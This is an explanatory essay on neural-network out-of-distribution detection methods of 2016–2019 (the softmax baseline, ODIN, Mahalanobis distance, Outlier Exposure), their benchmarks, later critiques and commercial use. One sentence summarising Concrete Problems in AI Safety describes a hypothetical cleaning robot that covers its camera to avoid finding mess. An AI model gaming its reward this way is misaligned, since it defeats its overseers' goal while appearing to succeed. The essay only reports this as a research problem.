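# Benchmarks and researchers' careers as the legacy of anomaly detection work before 2020

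## What the anomaly detection work was and what the claim about its legacy says

Anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs that do not belong with the normal data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces this old statistical problem to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that deviates markedly from the rest. Between 2016 and 2019, a group of machine learning researchers, several of them worried about accidents with AI, worked on the problem for neural networks, the programs behind modern image and speech recognition, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They wanted some warning when a network received an input unlike its training data. Members of the group also built public tests that other researchers adopted, and some later founded organisations devoted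 to AI safety. This is the basis for the claim that the lasting legacy of those years was the tests and the researchers' careers rather than the detectors.

### A classifier and a photograph outside its classes

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Its makers collect thousands of correctly labeled photographs, and training adjusts the network until its answers mostly match the labels. The training distribution is the pool the photographs came from, including its peculiarities (house pets, daylight, phone cameras).

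For each photograph, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the logits are 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the results are 54.6 and 2.7, so the probability of cat is 54.6 divided by 57.3, or about 95%.

The same program would also have to label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", an example that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses against the whole field. The program has no third class, and the two probabilities must still add up to 100%. If the logits are 2 and 0.5, it answers "cat" with 82% probability. Training taught the network to separate cats from dogs but not to separate either from airplanes, so an airplane that shares a few cat-like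 features can get a very confident label. The airplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a different source or category than the training data.

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector, the softmax baseline, uses the class probabilities that the classifier already produces and flags an input when the highest one is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

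### Scoring a detector

Suppose the anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class probability, and seven photographs (all invented) get these scores:

| Photograph | Normal or abnormal | Highest class probability | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | normal | 98% | 0.02 |
| Cat in a garden | normal | 95% | 0.05 |
| Dog on a beach | normal | 90% | 0.10 |
| Dog at night | normal | 70% | 0.30 |
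| Teapot | abnormal | 92% | 0.08 |
| Airplane | abnormal | 82% | 0.18 |
| Page of text | abnormal | 55% | 0.45 |

With the threshold at 0.15, the detector catches the airplane and the page of text, misses the teapot and raises a false alarm over the dog at night. With the threshold at 0.07, it catches all three abnormal photographs but raises two false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how much harm misses and false alarms each do, and a researcher comparing two detectors would rather not have to decide that first.

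The usual solution is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random abnormal input above a random normal one. Three abnormal and four normal photographs make twelve pairs of one abnormal and one normal photograph. The page of text scores above all four normal photographs, the airplane above three and the teapot above two. The detector therefore ranks nine of the twelve pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

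Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC, because if one photograph in a hundred is abnormal, a rule that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. But as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, AUROC takes no account of how rare abnormal inputs are. If ten of 10,000 photographs are abnormal, the detector above, with its threshold at 0.15, catches about seven of them and raises roughly 2,500 false alarms. That is too many for practical use, yet its AUROC is still 75%. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) likewise call for detectors that miss little and raise few false alarms, since human operators tire of false alarms. A respectable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that anyone could use the detector in a product.

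### Why safety researchers took it up

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed five research problems about accidents and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Several of the six later led AI companies or safety organisations. The robot might knock over a vase because it was told only to clean up the mess (side effects), or cover its camera so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). It might need more checking than any human has time for (scalable oversight), or push a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens (safe exploration). The fifth problem was robustness to distributional change, where habits the robot picked up on a factory floor, such as using harsh chemicals, could do damage in an office.

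They worried that this last problem could cause failures that nobody noticed. Some of the authors had built speech recognisers, and had watched systems trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in the wrong transcript. A medical classifier could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody sends the case to a doctor. They therefore wanted a model to perform well often on new data, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a human. One experiment they proposed was to build a speech recogniser that is well calibrated on noisy and accented speech as well as on its usual test set, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

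Hendrycks and Gimpel released the softmax baseline four months later. They cite *Concrete Problems* twice in their opening paragraph, once for silent failures and once for the statement that estimating when a model is wrong matters greatly to AI safety. Citations in an introduction are weak evidence of motive by themselves. But Li and colleagues, who are not trying to flatter the field, also describe *Concrete Problems* as the call to action, followed shortly by the softmax baseline and then by many more methods. The agenda also spread beyond this circle. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) included distributional shift among the safety problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents.

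Many of the same researchers worked on more than one of these papers. Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley wrote the softmax baseline with Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and the first of the well-known image benchmarks with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. Steven Basart of the University of Chicago, Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois and Dawn Song of Berkeley appear repeatedly on the later papers. So does Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems* at Stanford before moving to Berkeley and is therefore the most direct personal link between the agenda and the benchmarks. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* were at Google, and Google researchers also co-wrote a 2020 benchmark.

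They were one group within a larger field. Salehi and colleagues list thirteen notable methods from 2016 to 2019, from communities that called the task novelty detection, open-set recognition or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and borrowed little from one another. Here, "anomaly detection" refers to all of this work.

### Flagging a strange input and classifying it correctly

A photograph of a cat in thick fog and a photograph of an airplane are both unlike the training data, but they call for different behaviour. A good classifier should still label the foggy cat "cat". None of its labels fits the airplane, so the best it can do is flag the image. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving right answers when its inputs change, while detection is noticing that they have changed.

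The clearest illustration is a pair of image sets from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). Both build on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A holds 7,500 difficult photographs of things that belong to ImageNet classes, and it tests whether a model names them correctly. ImageNet-O holds 2,000 photographs of things outside those classes, and it tests whether a detector ranks them as more anomalous than ordinary ImageNet photographs. An ideal system would be confident and correct on the first set and unsure on the second.

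Each set is a benchmark, a fixed public set of test items with a fixed score, used to compare models. The claim about legacy usually rests on three others:

- ImageNet-C consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage added by software.
- ImageNet-R consists of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions for language models in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

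All three benchmarks score a model on whether its answers are right, and none scores a detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) make this distinction for ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, where they separate their work from work on "unknown unknowns", their term for the detection problem. Five years after *Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Steinhardt and John Schulman also co-wrote, put the two under separate headings. It described robustness as withstanding hazards and monitoring as identifying them, and placed anomaly detection under monitoring.

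If "the anomaly detection work" means the detectors and the tests made for them, the claim's three celebrated benchmarks were never part of it. There is also a case for a broader reading that includes them. *Concrete Problems* put performing well on new data and recognising bad performance under a single heading, as two halves of one goal. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gathers ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-R and a benchmark for spotting foreign objects in street scenes into one long work, which suggests that the researchers involved saw a single programme. The two readings are easy to confuse because researchers write "out-of-distribution" both for inputs a model should flag and for inputs it should get right.

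The broader reading is the fairer one to test, since the claim fails by definition on the narrow one. But on the broader reading, the benchmarks no longer automatically count as products of the anomaly detection work, so the connection has to be shown for each one.

### Three parts, three questions

The claim is that the benchmarks and the researchers' careers lasted, but the detectors did not. Each of these three parts could be true without the others.

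*Use* means that people still rely on the thing, *descent* that it came from the anomaly detection work, and *dependence* that it needed that work in order to exist. A benchmark can descend from the work without depending on it, if another group was about to publish something similar anyway. Likewise, a researcher who started out in anomaly detection may still have been likely to found a safety organisation after starting somewhere else. Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns what would have happened without the work, and the evidence is mostly indirect, such as rival projects from the same months, researchers' stated reasons and their earlier interests.

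We need to distinguish between levels of use, especially for detectors. At the weakest level, researchers cite a detector as a baseline, an older method that a new one has to beat. At the next level, researchers still develop the method or apply it to new models. At the strongest level, the detector runs on real inputs in a deployed product, and its flags trigger some action.

The third part of the claim is false even in its weakest form. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that the whole approach rests on a mistake, but they still described the softmax baseline as highly competitive with the more elaborate methods that followed it.

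Use in research is harder to interpret. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work built on models that learn from images and text together, such as CLIP. Up to June 2024, they found thirteen papers at leading venues on OOD detection and six on sensory anomaly detection, which includes spotting defects in manufactured goods. They found none on open-set recognition, whose test designs OOD detection had adopted. Research on another branch, in which models learn a single normal category and flag everything else, dwindled partly because its benchmarks were saturated, meaning that leading models scored so high (about 99%) that the benchmarks could no longer distinguish them.

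Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is still active, but the task has changed. With CLIP, a user enters a list of class names and the detector flags any image that matches none of them, even if similar images were in the training data. Under the 2016 definition, some of those images would not count as out-of-distribution. Activity in the field therefore doesn't prove that the detectors of 2016 to 2019 survive in it, and a count of conference papers doesn't show what runs in a car or a hospital. Only the strongest version of the claim about detectors is worth debating.

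### The dates

Descent also has to fit the calendar.

- **June 2016:** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **October 2016:** the softmax baseline.
- **July 2018:** ImageNet-C, in a preprint by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*.
- **July 2019:** ImageNet-A.
- **November 2019:** the street-scene benchmark, CAOS, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.
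- **January 2020:** ImageNet-O, in a revision of the ImageNet-A paper.
- **June 2020:** ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- **September 2020:** MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.

Of the three benchmarks in the claim, only ImageNet-C came out between 2016 and 2019. The claim leaves out the two benchmarks on the list that test anomaly detectors, CAOS and ImageNet-O.

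ImageNet-R and MMLU can at most be descendants of the anomaly detection work, and showing that they are requires evidence of a link. Shared authorship is the easiest link to show. Five of MMLU's seven authors had also written the CAOS paper. But if shared authorship were enough, anything these people did afterwards would count as a legacy of anomaly detection, and the claim about benchmarks would be no different from the claim about careers. Better evidence would be a method borrowed from the earlier work or a stated reason for connecting the benchmarks to it.

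ImageNet-R's stated purpose was partly to test whether gains on artificial corruptions, like those in ImageNet-C, carry over to changes that occur naturally, which other researchers had doubted. MMLU was meant to provide a harder language benchmark, because language models had caught up with the existing ones, in one case within a year of the benchmark's release. The MMLU paper also reports that the average confidence of GPT-3, the largest language model tested, was up to 24 percentage points away from its actual accuracy. This result measures calibration, which is close to what *Concrete Problems* had called for, but it is a side finding in a paper about how much language models know.

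## The softmax baseline and the detectors that followed it

Hendrycks and Gimpel released the softmax baseline in October 2016 to predict a classifier's mistakes and to detect inputs from a different distribution than its training data. They used one score for both tasks, and much of the later argument about detectors is over whether one score can do both.

### The baseline step by step

The method works on any classifier that someone has already trained, since it uses only the highest class probability. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and four photographs get these logits (all invented):

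| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Truck | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 10 | 2 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Cat that looks a bit like a dog | 10 | 7 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Teapot | 6 | 2 | 2 | 96.5% |
| Page of text | 2 | 1 | 1 | 57.6% |

With the threshold at 90%, the detector flags the page of text and misses the teapot. Any threshold high enough to flag the teapot would also flag one of the cats, which scores lower. This happens because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The teapot's top logit is just 6, but that is 4 above each of the other two, while the dog-like cat's "cat" logit is only 3 above its "dog" logit.

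Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that these probabilities were poor measures of confidence. When they fed random noise to a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. But the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. The paper's main finding was that a badly calibrated probability can still be useful, since a detector only needs strange inputs to rank below normal ones.

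### What it caught and what it missed

For photographs they used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour images in ten classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes. The strange images came from SUN, which contains scenes in 397 categories. The baseline reached an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10 and 91% with CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. For predicting the classifier's mistakes, the figures were 93% and 87%.

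Results on text were more uneven. A classifier trained on film reviews could tell them apart from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. When the researchers trained a classifier on 15 of 20 internet newsgroups and tested it with posts from the other five as the strange inputs, the AUROC was 75%. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was only 61% on blog posts, and the program's average confidence on them was 93%. The baseline did best when the strange inputs were very unlike the normal ones.

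The speech tests were similar to what *Concrete Problems* had proposed four months earlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recogniser on clean English recordings, then mixed in noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains at 30% volume. A person could still hear the speaker clearly, but the recogniser's errors more than doubled. The baseline distinguished noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 98% for all eight kinds of noise, and Chinese speech from English with an AUROC of 85%.

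They then tried a different network, one that labels short slices of sound. Noise hardly affected its error rate, which was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. The baseline's average AUROC fell to 80% with this network, because the score tracked errors more closely than it tracked unusual inputs. The recordings were just as noisy as before, but the noise caused few extra mistakes, so the network's confidence was less useful for telling distorted speech from clean speech.

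For such cases they built an "abnormality module" by attaching a second network that reconstructs the input and training a further part to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise. This raised the average AUROC to 97% on real-world noises that were not in the module's training data. The module was more complicated than the baseline, though, and the papers on the four best-known successors all compared their methods with the baseline instead.

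### Rules for a competition

Hendrycks and Gimpel also set out how researchers should compare detectors. They named standard tasks in vision, text and speech, and two metrics. The metrics were AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which accounts for how rare the abnormal inputs are. They gave two ways to obtain abnormal inputs, which were to take them from another dataset or to distort normal ones realistically. Hendrycks later used distortion again in ImageNet-C.

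Hendrycks and Gimpel invited other researchers to beat the baseline and asked them to test on several kinds of data, since results on images might not carry over to other kinds, and to report the classifier's accuracy as well. They did not insist on particular datasets or networks, because those would change. The paper therefore supplied a testing procedure rather than a benchmark in the strict sense, which would have a fixed set of items.

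Other researchers quickly accepted the invitation. In June 2017, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) wrote in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that they followed the 2016 setting for choosing strange images, and they reported gains over the baseline. This line of detectors is therefore easy to trace to the 2016 paper. But most of the new methods were tested on small photographs, and the advice to test on text and speech as well had less effect.

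### Better use of the logits

Liang and colleagues called their detector ODIN. It makes two changes to the baseline. The first is to divide every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

score = exp(z_max / T) ÷ Σ exp(zᵢ / T)

Here z_max is the largest logit, and the sum runs over all the classes. At T = 1 the score is the baseline and depends mostly on the closest rival class. At high temperatures it depends more on how far the top logit is above all the others, as Salehi and colleagues explain. With T = 10, the dog-like cat in the table scores 47% and the teapot 43%, which is the right order. Liang and colleagues used temperatures up to T = 1,000.

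ODIN's other change is to adjust the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log score)

The gradient ∇ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the score, and ε is the tiny step size. Taking this step raises the scores of normal images more than those of strange ones, which widens the gap between them.

In the headline test, the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the strange images were cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the baseline also accepted 34.7% of the strange ones, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. Guessing would have accepted 95%. On a harder pairing, CIFAR-100 against resized Tiny ImageNet images, the baseline accepted 82.2% and ODIN accepted 44.3%.

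For each collection of strange images, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose *T* and ε, then tested on the rest. Someone deploying a detector doesn't usually have 1,000 examples of the anomaly it will encounter. Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) still treated tuning on strange images as a defect and offered a way to choose ε without them.

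Three years after ODIN, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, fixed the teapot problem more directly. They replaced the highest probability with a quantity called energy:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zᵢ)

Normal inputs should have low energy, so −E should be high. It is 10.05 for the dog-like cat and 6.04 for the teapot. The softmax baseline loses this difference because the logarithm of its score equals E + z_max. For normal images, z_max tends to be high and E low, so the two partly cancel. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image got a softmax score of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number got 0.99, but their −E values were 11.19 and 7.11.

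The energy score needs no tuning or retraining. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six collections of strange images, it cut the average share accepted as normal at a single threshold from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on photographs of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

### Distance from the training data

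Before a network computes its logits, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features, which summarise what the training found useful for telling the classes apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested in 2016 that an input unusually far from others of its predicted class might be out-of-distribution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on a similar idea. They computed the average features μₖ of each class *k*, and a single matrix Σ that records how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

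distance = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

Here f(x) is the features of the input. The matrix makes distance count for less in directions where normal images vary a lot. Suppose cat images have a standard deviation of 2 on one feature and 0.5 on another, and the two features vary independently. An input that is 2 units from the cat average on only the first feature has a squared distance of (2 ÷ 2)² = 1, while an input that is 2 units away on only the second has a squared distance of (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16.

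The headline result came from a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against LSUN, a collection of scenes. With 95% of normal images accepted, ODIN caught 45.6% of the scenes and the new detector 90.9%. But the full detector included more than the distance. Lee and colleagues also adjusted the image slightly, as in ODIN, and combined distances from many layers of the network. Their breakdown for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers separates the contributions:

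| Detector | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With the image adjustment | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With the adjustment and all layers | 96.4% | 99.1% |

On this test the distance alone beat the baseline but lost clearly to ODIN, so the extras did much of the work.

### Training with outliers

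The detectors above can all run on a classifier whose training involved only normal images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training instead. They showed the classifier a large, varied collection of irrelevant images and trained it to be unsure about them:

loss = (usual loss on normal images) + λ · (distance from uniform on outliers)

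The last term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, for instance 10% on each of ten classes. Its weight, λ, was 0.5 for images. At test time, the softmax baseline still detects the anomalies.

The researchers took the outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. The average AUROC on other collections of anomalous images rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and with Tiny ImageNet as the normal data it rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they did not tune the method to each test collection. The training also carried over to quite different anomalies. A classifier of house numbers that had trained with photographs as outliers could flag emojis. Images with artificial noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised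 the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other anomalies.

Liu and colleagues later combined the two ideas by training the energy to be low on normal images and high on outliers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this method accepted 3.3% of strange images as normal, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure.

These figures cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the papers measure errors differently. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and counted false alarms, while Liang and colleagues set it to accept 95% of normal images and counted missed anomalies. Both call the result the false positive rate at 95%. Results also depend on the network. With CIFAR-10 as the normal images and house numbers as the anomalies, the same softmax baseline missed 67.5% of anomalies in Lee and colleagues' tests and 48.5% in those of Liu and colleagues.

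### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

By 2025 researchers had been improving on these scores for almost nine years. Li and colleagues argued that the improvements could not solve the problem, because the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label, while Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual. Either can be a good clue, but an input can come from a different distribution without making the classifier uncertain or having unusual features. The conference version, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, but experiments support its argument.

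In the simplest experiment, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, until it reached 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Nothing in the training had required the network to separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost exactly with the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, about the same as for real trucks.

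Detectors can also mistake normal photographs for anomalies. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues tested how well detectors based on the logits could separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects outside the 1,000 classes, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Three classes are very few, and a critic could dismiss the dog experiment as a toy. The oracle experiment was meant to measure the problem at a realistic scale. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of strange images. For each combination they trained a simple classifier, the oracle, to tell normal features from strange ones, with examples of both. No ordinary detector gets that help. On the harder collections the oracle still made errors, and Li and colleagues call these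 irreducible: if the features of a strange image look like those of a normal one, no score computed from the features can separate them. (Their oracle can only draw straight boundaries, so its error is an estimate of this limit and not a proof of it.)

The researchers also tested the Mahalanobis detector with only the most helpful feature directions, which they selected using the anomalous images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped on one dataset made the detector worse on others. The features often contained the information needed to detect an anomaly, but it was hard to know which directions to use without seeing the anomaly first.

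### Why scale and outliers do not repair it

A larger network trained on more varied data develops more features, and some of them will happen to separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues accept that this helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the softmax baseline accepted 77% of strange images with ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, and 56% with ViT-G/14, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. But progress was slow. Even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best of six detectors did much worse than the oracle. Some of the best results with large networks are also suspect, because the pre-training data included the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn.

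Outlier Exposure seems a more direct fix, since it trains the classifier on examples of unusual inputs. Li and colleagues object that the classifier can still choose only among its original classes, and that features that reveal one kind of outlier often miss another. But in their own experiments, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with unfamiliar classes, though not on handwritten digits.

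Li and colleagues found a larger drop, of more than 10%, in accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy images. Training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images can make it worse at recognising a cat in fog. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible effect on accuracy, but they measured it on ordinary test images, and mostly after briefly retraining a finished classifier. Li and colleagues trained their classifier from scratch with a different set of outliers, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell too.

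Adding a "none of the above" class had the same problem. Researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans under "other" but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Li and colleagues remark that the softmax baseline remains competitive, and their results partly support this. On ImageNet-OOD, the baseline accepted fewer anomalous images than the energy score did with ResNet-50, but it did clearly worse with ViT-G/14. Their remark reflects well on the 2016 paper, but it also suggests that little of the successors' large gains on CIFAR carried over to harder tests.

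### Replies from detection researchers

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) contains the best reply on outlier training to the objection that detectors measure the wrong thing, which Li and colleagues raised three years later. It proves that when the energy method of Liu and colleagues trains on outliers, −E for an ideal model increases linearly with the probability that the input came from the normal data and not from the outliers. Ranking inputs by energy is then the same as ranking them by that probability, which is very close to what Li and colleagues say detectors should estimate, so their objection does not hold for this method.

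It partly holds for Outlier Exposure with the softmax score. If training gives normal images and outliers equal weight, the ideal highest probability is

p(normal) · (p(top class) − 1/K) + 1/K

where K is the number of classes and p(top class) assumes that the input is normal. With ten classes, a certainly normal photograph that could equally be a cat or a dog scores 50%. A photograph that is as likely to be an outlier as not, but could only be a cat if it is normal, scores 55%. The detector would rank the normal photograph as the stranger one, which is the confusion that Li and colleagues describe.

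The proof covers outliers like those in training but not anomalies that resemble none of them, and on those anomalies Li and colleagues have the stronger case. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend a related approach, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under the normal data and under some alternative. The ratio also measures the right thing, but someone still has to supply the alternative.

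Another reply is that the "irreducible" error is irreducible only for detectors limited to the features Li and colleagues examined, which come from the end of the network. Information missing there may still exist in earlier layers. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports that strange images overlap more with normal ones at the final layer, even though the classes are easier to tell apart there. Adding a score for the input's whole path through the layers reduced errors in 150 of 160 comparisons with one version of the Mahalanobis detector, and in 135 of 160 with a method based on nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues had already improved detection by combining layers in 2018.

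Researchers also disagree about what detectors are for. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined", because some researchers want to detect new classes and others want to detect failures. If the goal is to detect failures, a low softmax score is a sensible signal, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had put error prediction first. A detector with this goal does not need to flag a foggy image of a cat that the classifier labels correctly. But this defence does not apply to the dog experiment, because the detector misses a clear failure when the classifier calls a dog a cat.

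Li and colleagues would often prefer a model to cope with changed conditions than to flag them, but flags can still be useful in medical imaging. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied images containing ink marks, colour charts and other objects that were absent from training and can make a diagnostic model less accurate. Hospital records don't list such marks, so they can only be detected from the image. The researchers tested 40 detectors, including the softmax baseline, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and Outlier Exposure, and found a new weakness. Most detectors did worse when the mark looked unlike the part of the image that the model relies on. With a model for reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. They attribute this partly to colour changes shifting features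 in directions that already vary a lot in normal images, which the Mahalanobis formula discounts.

Some apparent failures come from badly built tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly strange class had been in the training data, and when Balachandran removed it and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The dog experiment does not have this flaw, since its network had never trained on dogs. On 19 clean tests, Balachandran also found the same gap as Li and colleagues. A classifier with labelled examples could pick out the strange inputs almost perfectly, but detectors without them could not.

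Recent results support the critics' view that detectors work poorly, and the defenders' view that researchers still build on the early ones. On the benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), every conventional classifier tested accepted most of the strange images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal ones, even with the best of 21 detectors for each model. Variants of the 2018 Mahalanobis score came first for six of the eight models, by small margins. Researchers have also applied the early ideas to language models. *AP-OOD* (2026), on detecting unfamiliar documents given to a text summariser, uses the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline, and its method can train on examples of outliers, as Outlier Exposure does.

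## Where such detectors are used today

A single detector from 2016 to 2019 used in a real product would refute the strongest version of the claim. But companies rarely publish details of what their products run. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe a factory system in unusual detail, and even they withhold their data and the machine's specifications under a non-disclosure agreement. A lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses such a detector.

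### The softmax baseline in commercial software

The clearest surviving example is in MATLAB, a programming environment for engineers. One of its add-on libraries can flag out-of-distribution inputs, and MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* shows users how. The library's "baseline" method comes directly from Hendrycks and Gimpel, whom the page cites, and scores each input by its highest softmax probability.

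The worked example uses simulations of a chemical plant with 52 measurement channels. The network learned to recognise normal operation and 17 faults, while three other faults were missing from its training. It was right 99.88% of the time on the conditions it knew, but it labelled every test simulation of the three unfamiliar faults "fault-free". The softmax score catches most of these errors, depending on the threshold:

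| Threshold | Known conditions accepted | Unfamiliar faults accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, chosen by eye | 88.2% | 0% |
| 0.9861, chosen by the software | 92.5% | 0.07% |
| Set to accept about 95% of known conditions | 94.6% | 30.4% |

The test contained 9,000 simulations of known conditions and 1,500 of unfamiliar faults. With the software's own threshold, the detector missed one unfamiliar fault but rejected about 670 results it should have accepted. A looser threshold accepted another 2% of the known conditions but missed 456 unfamiliar faults.

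These figures overstate the method's performance because, as with ODIN, examples of the same anomalies helped set the thresholds. In a fairer test, MathWorks replaced part of each normal signal with random noise to imitate a brief system failure. The network still classified the case shown as "fault-free", but the detector flagged most of the altered simulations, which lets a program reject the network's classification.

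MVTec, which makes software for factory cameras, added a similar feature to its HALCON package in version 24.11. In its example, a classifier trained only on glass bottles is given a metal object. A high "OOD score" shows that the object doesn't match the training data, and the user can have the machine stop. The feature was still in the manual for version 25.11.

The origin of HALCON's detector is harder to establish. MVTec's manual page for *fit_dl_out_of_distribution* gives no formula and cites no paper. The function needs the classifier's original training images, and it returns an error if a class has fewer than 15 of them or they vary too little. A method that measures distance from each class, like the one Lee and colleagues published in 2018, would need such images, but a simpler score might need them too if the software uses them to set the threshold.

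Neither company names a customer who uses the feature. Still, a feature that a company sells and maintains is better evidence of use than a citation, and it makes the claim that no detector survives hard to defend unless the claim is limited to documented installations.

### Factory inspection

The documented installations mostly use other methods. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, inspectors used to look through photographs of manufactured parts and record defects in a spreadsheet. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, describe the software that replaced this process. An anomaly detector produces a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a second model proposes an outline for each defect. The inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts the outline and decides whether the part passes. When they wrote, the system was in initial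 operational testing, and they had not yet measured whether it made inspection faster or more consistent.

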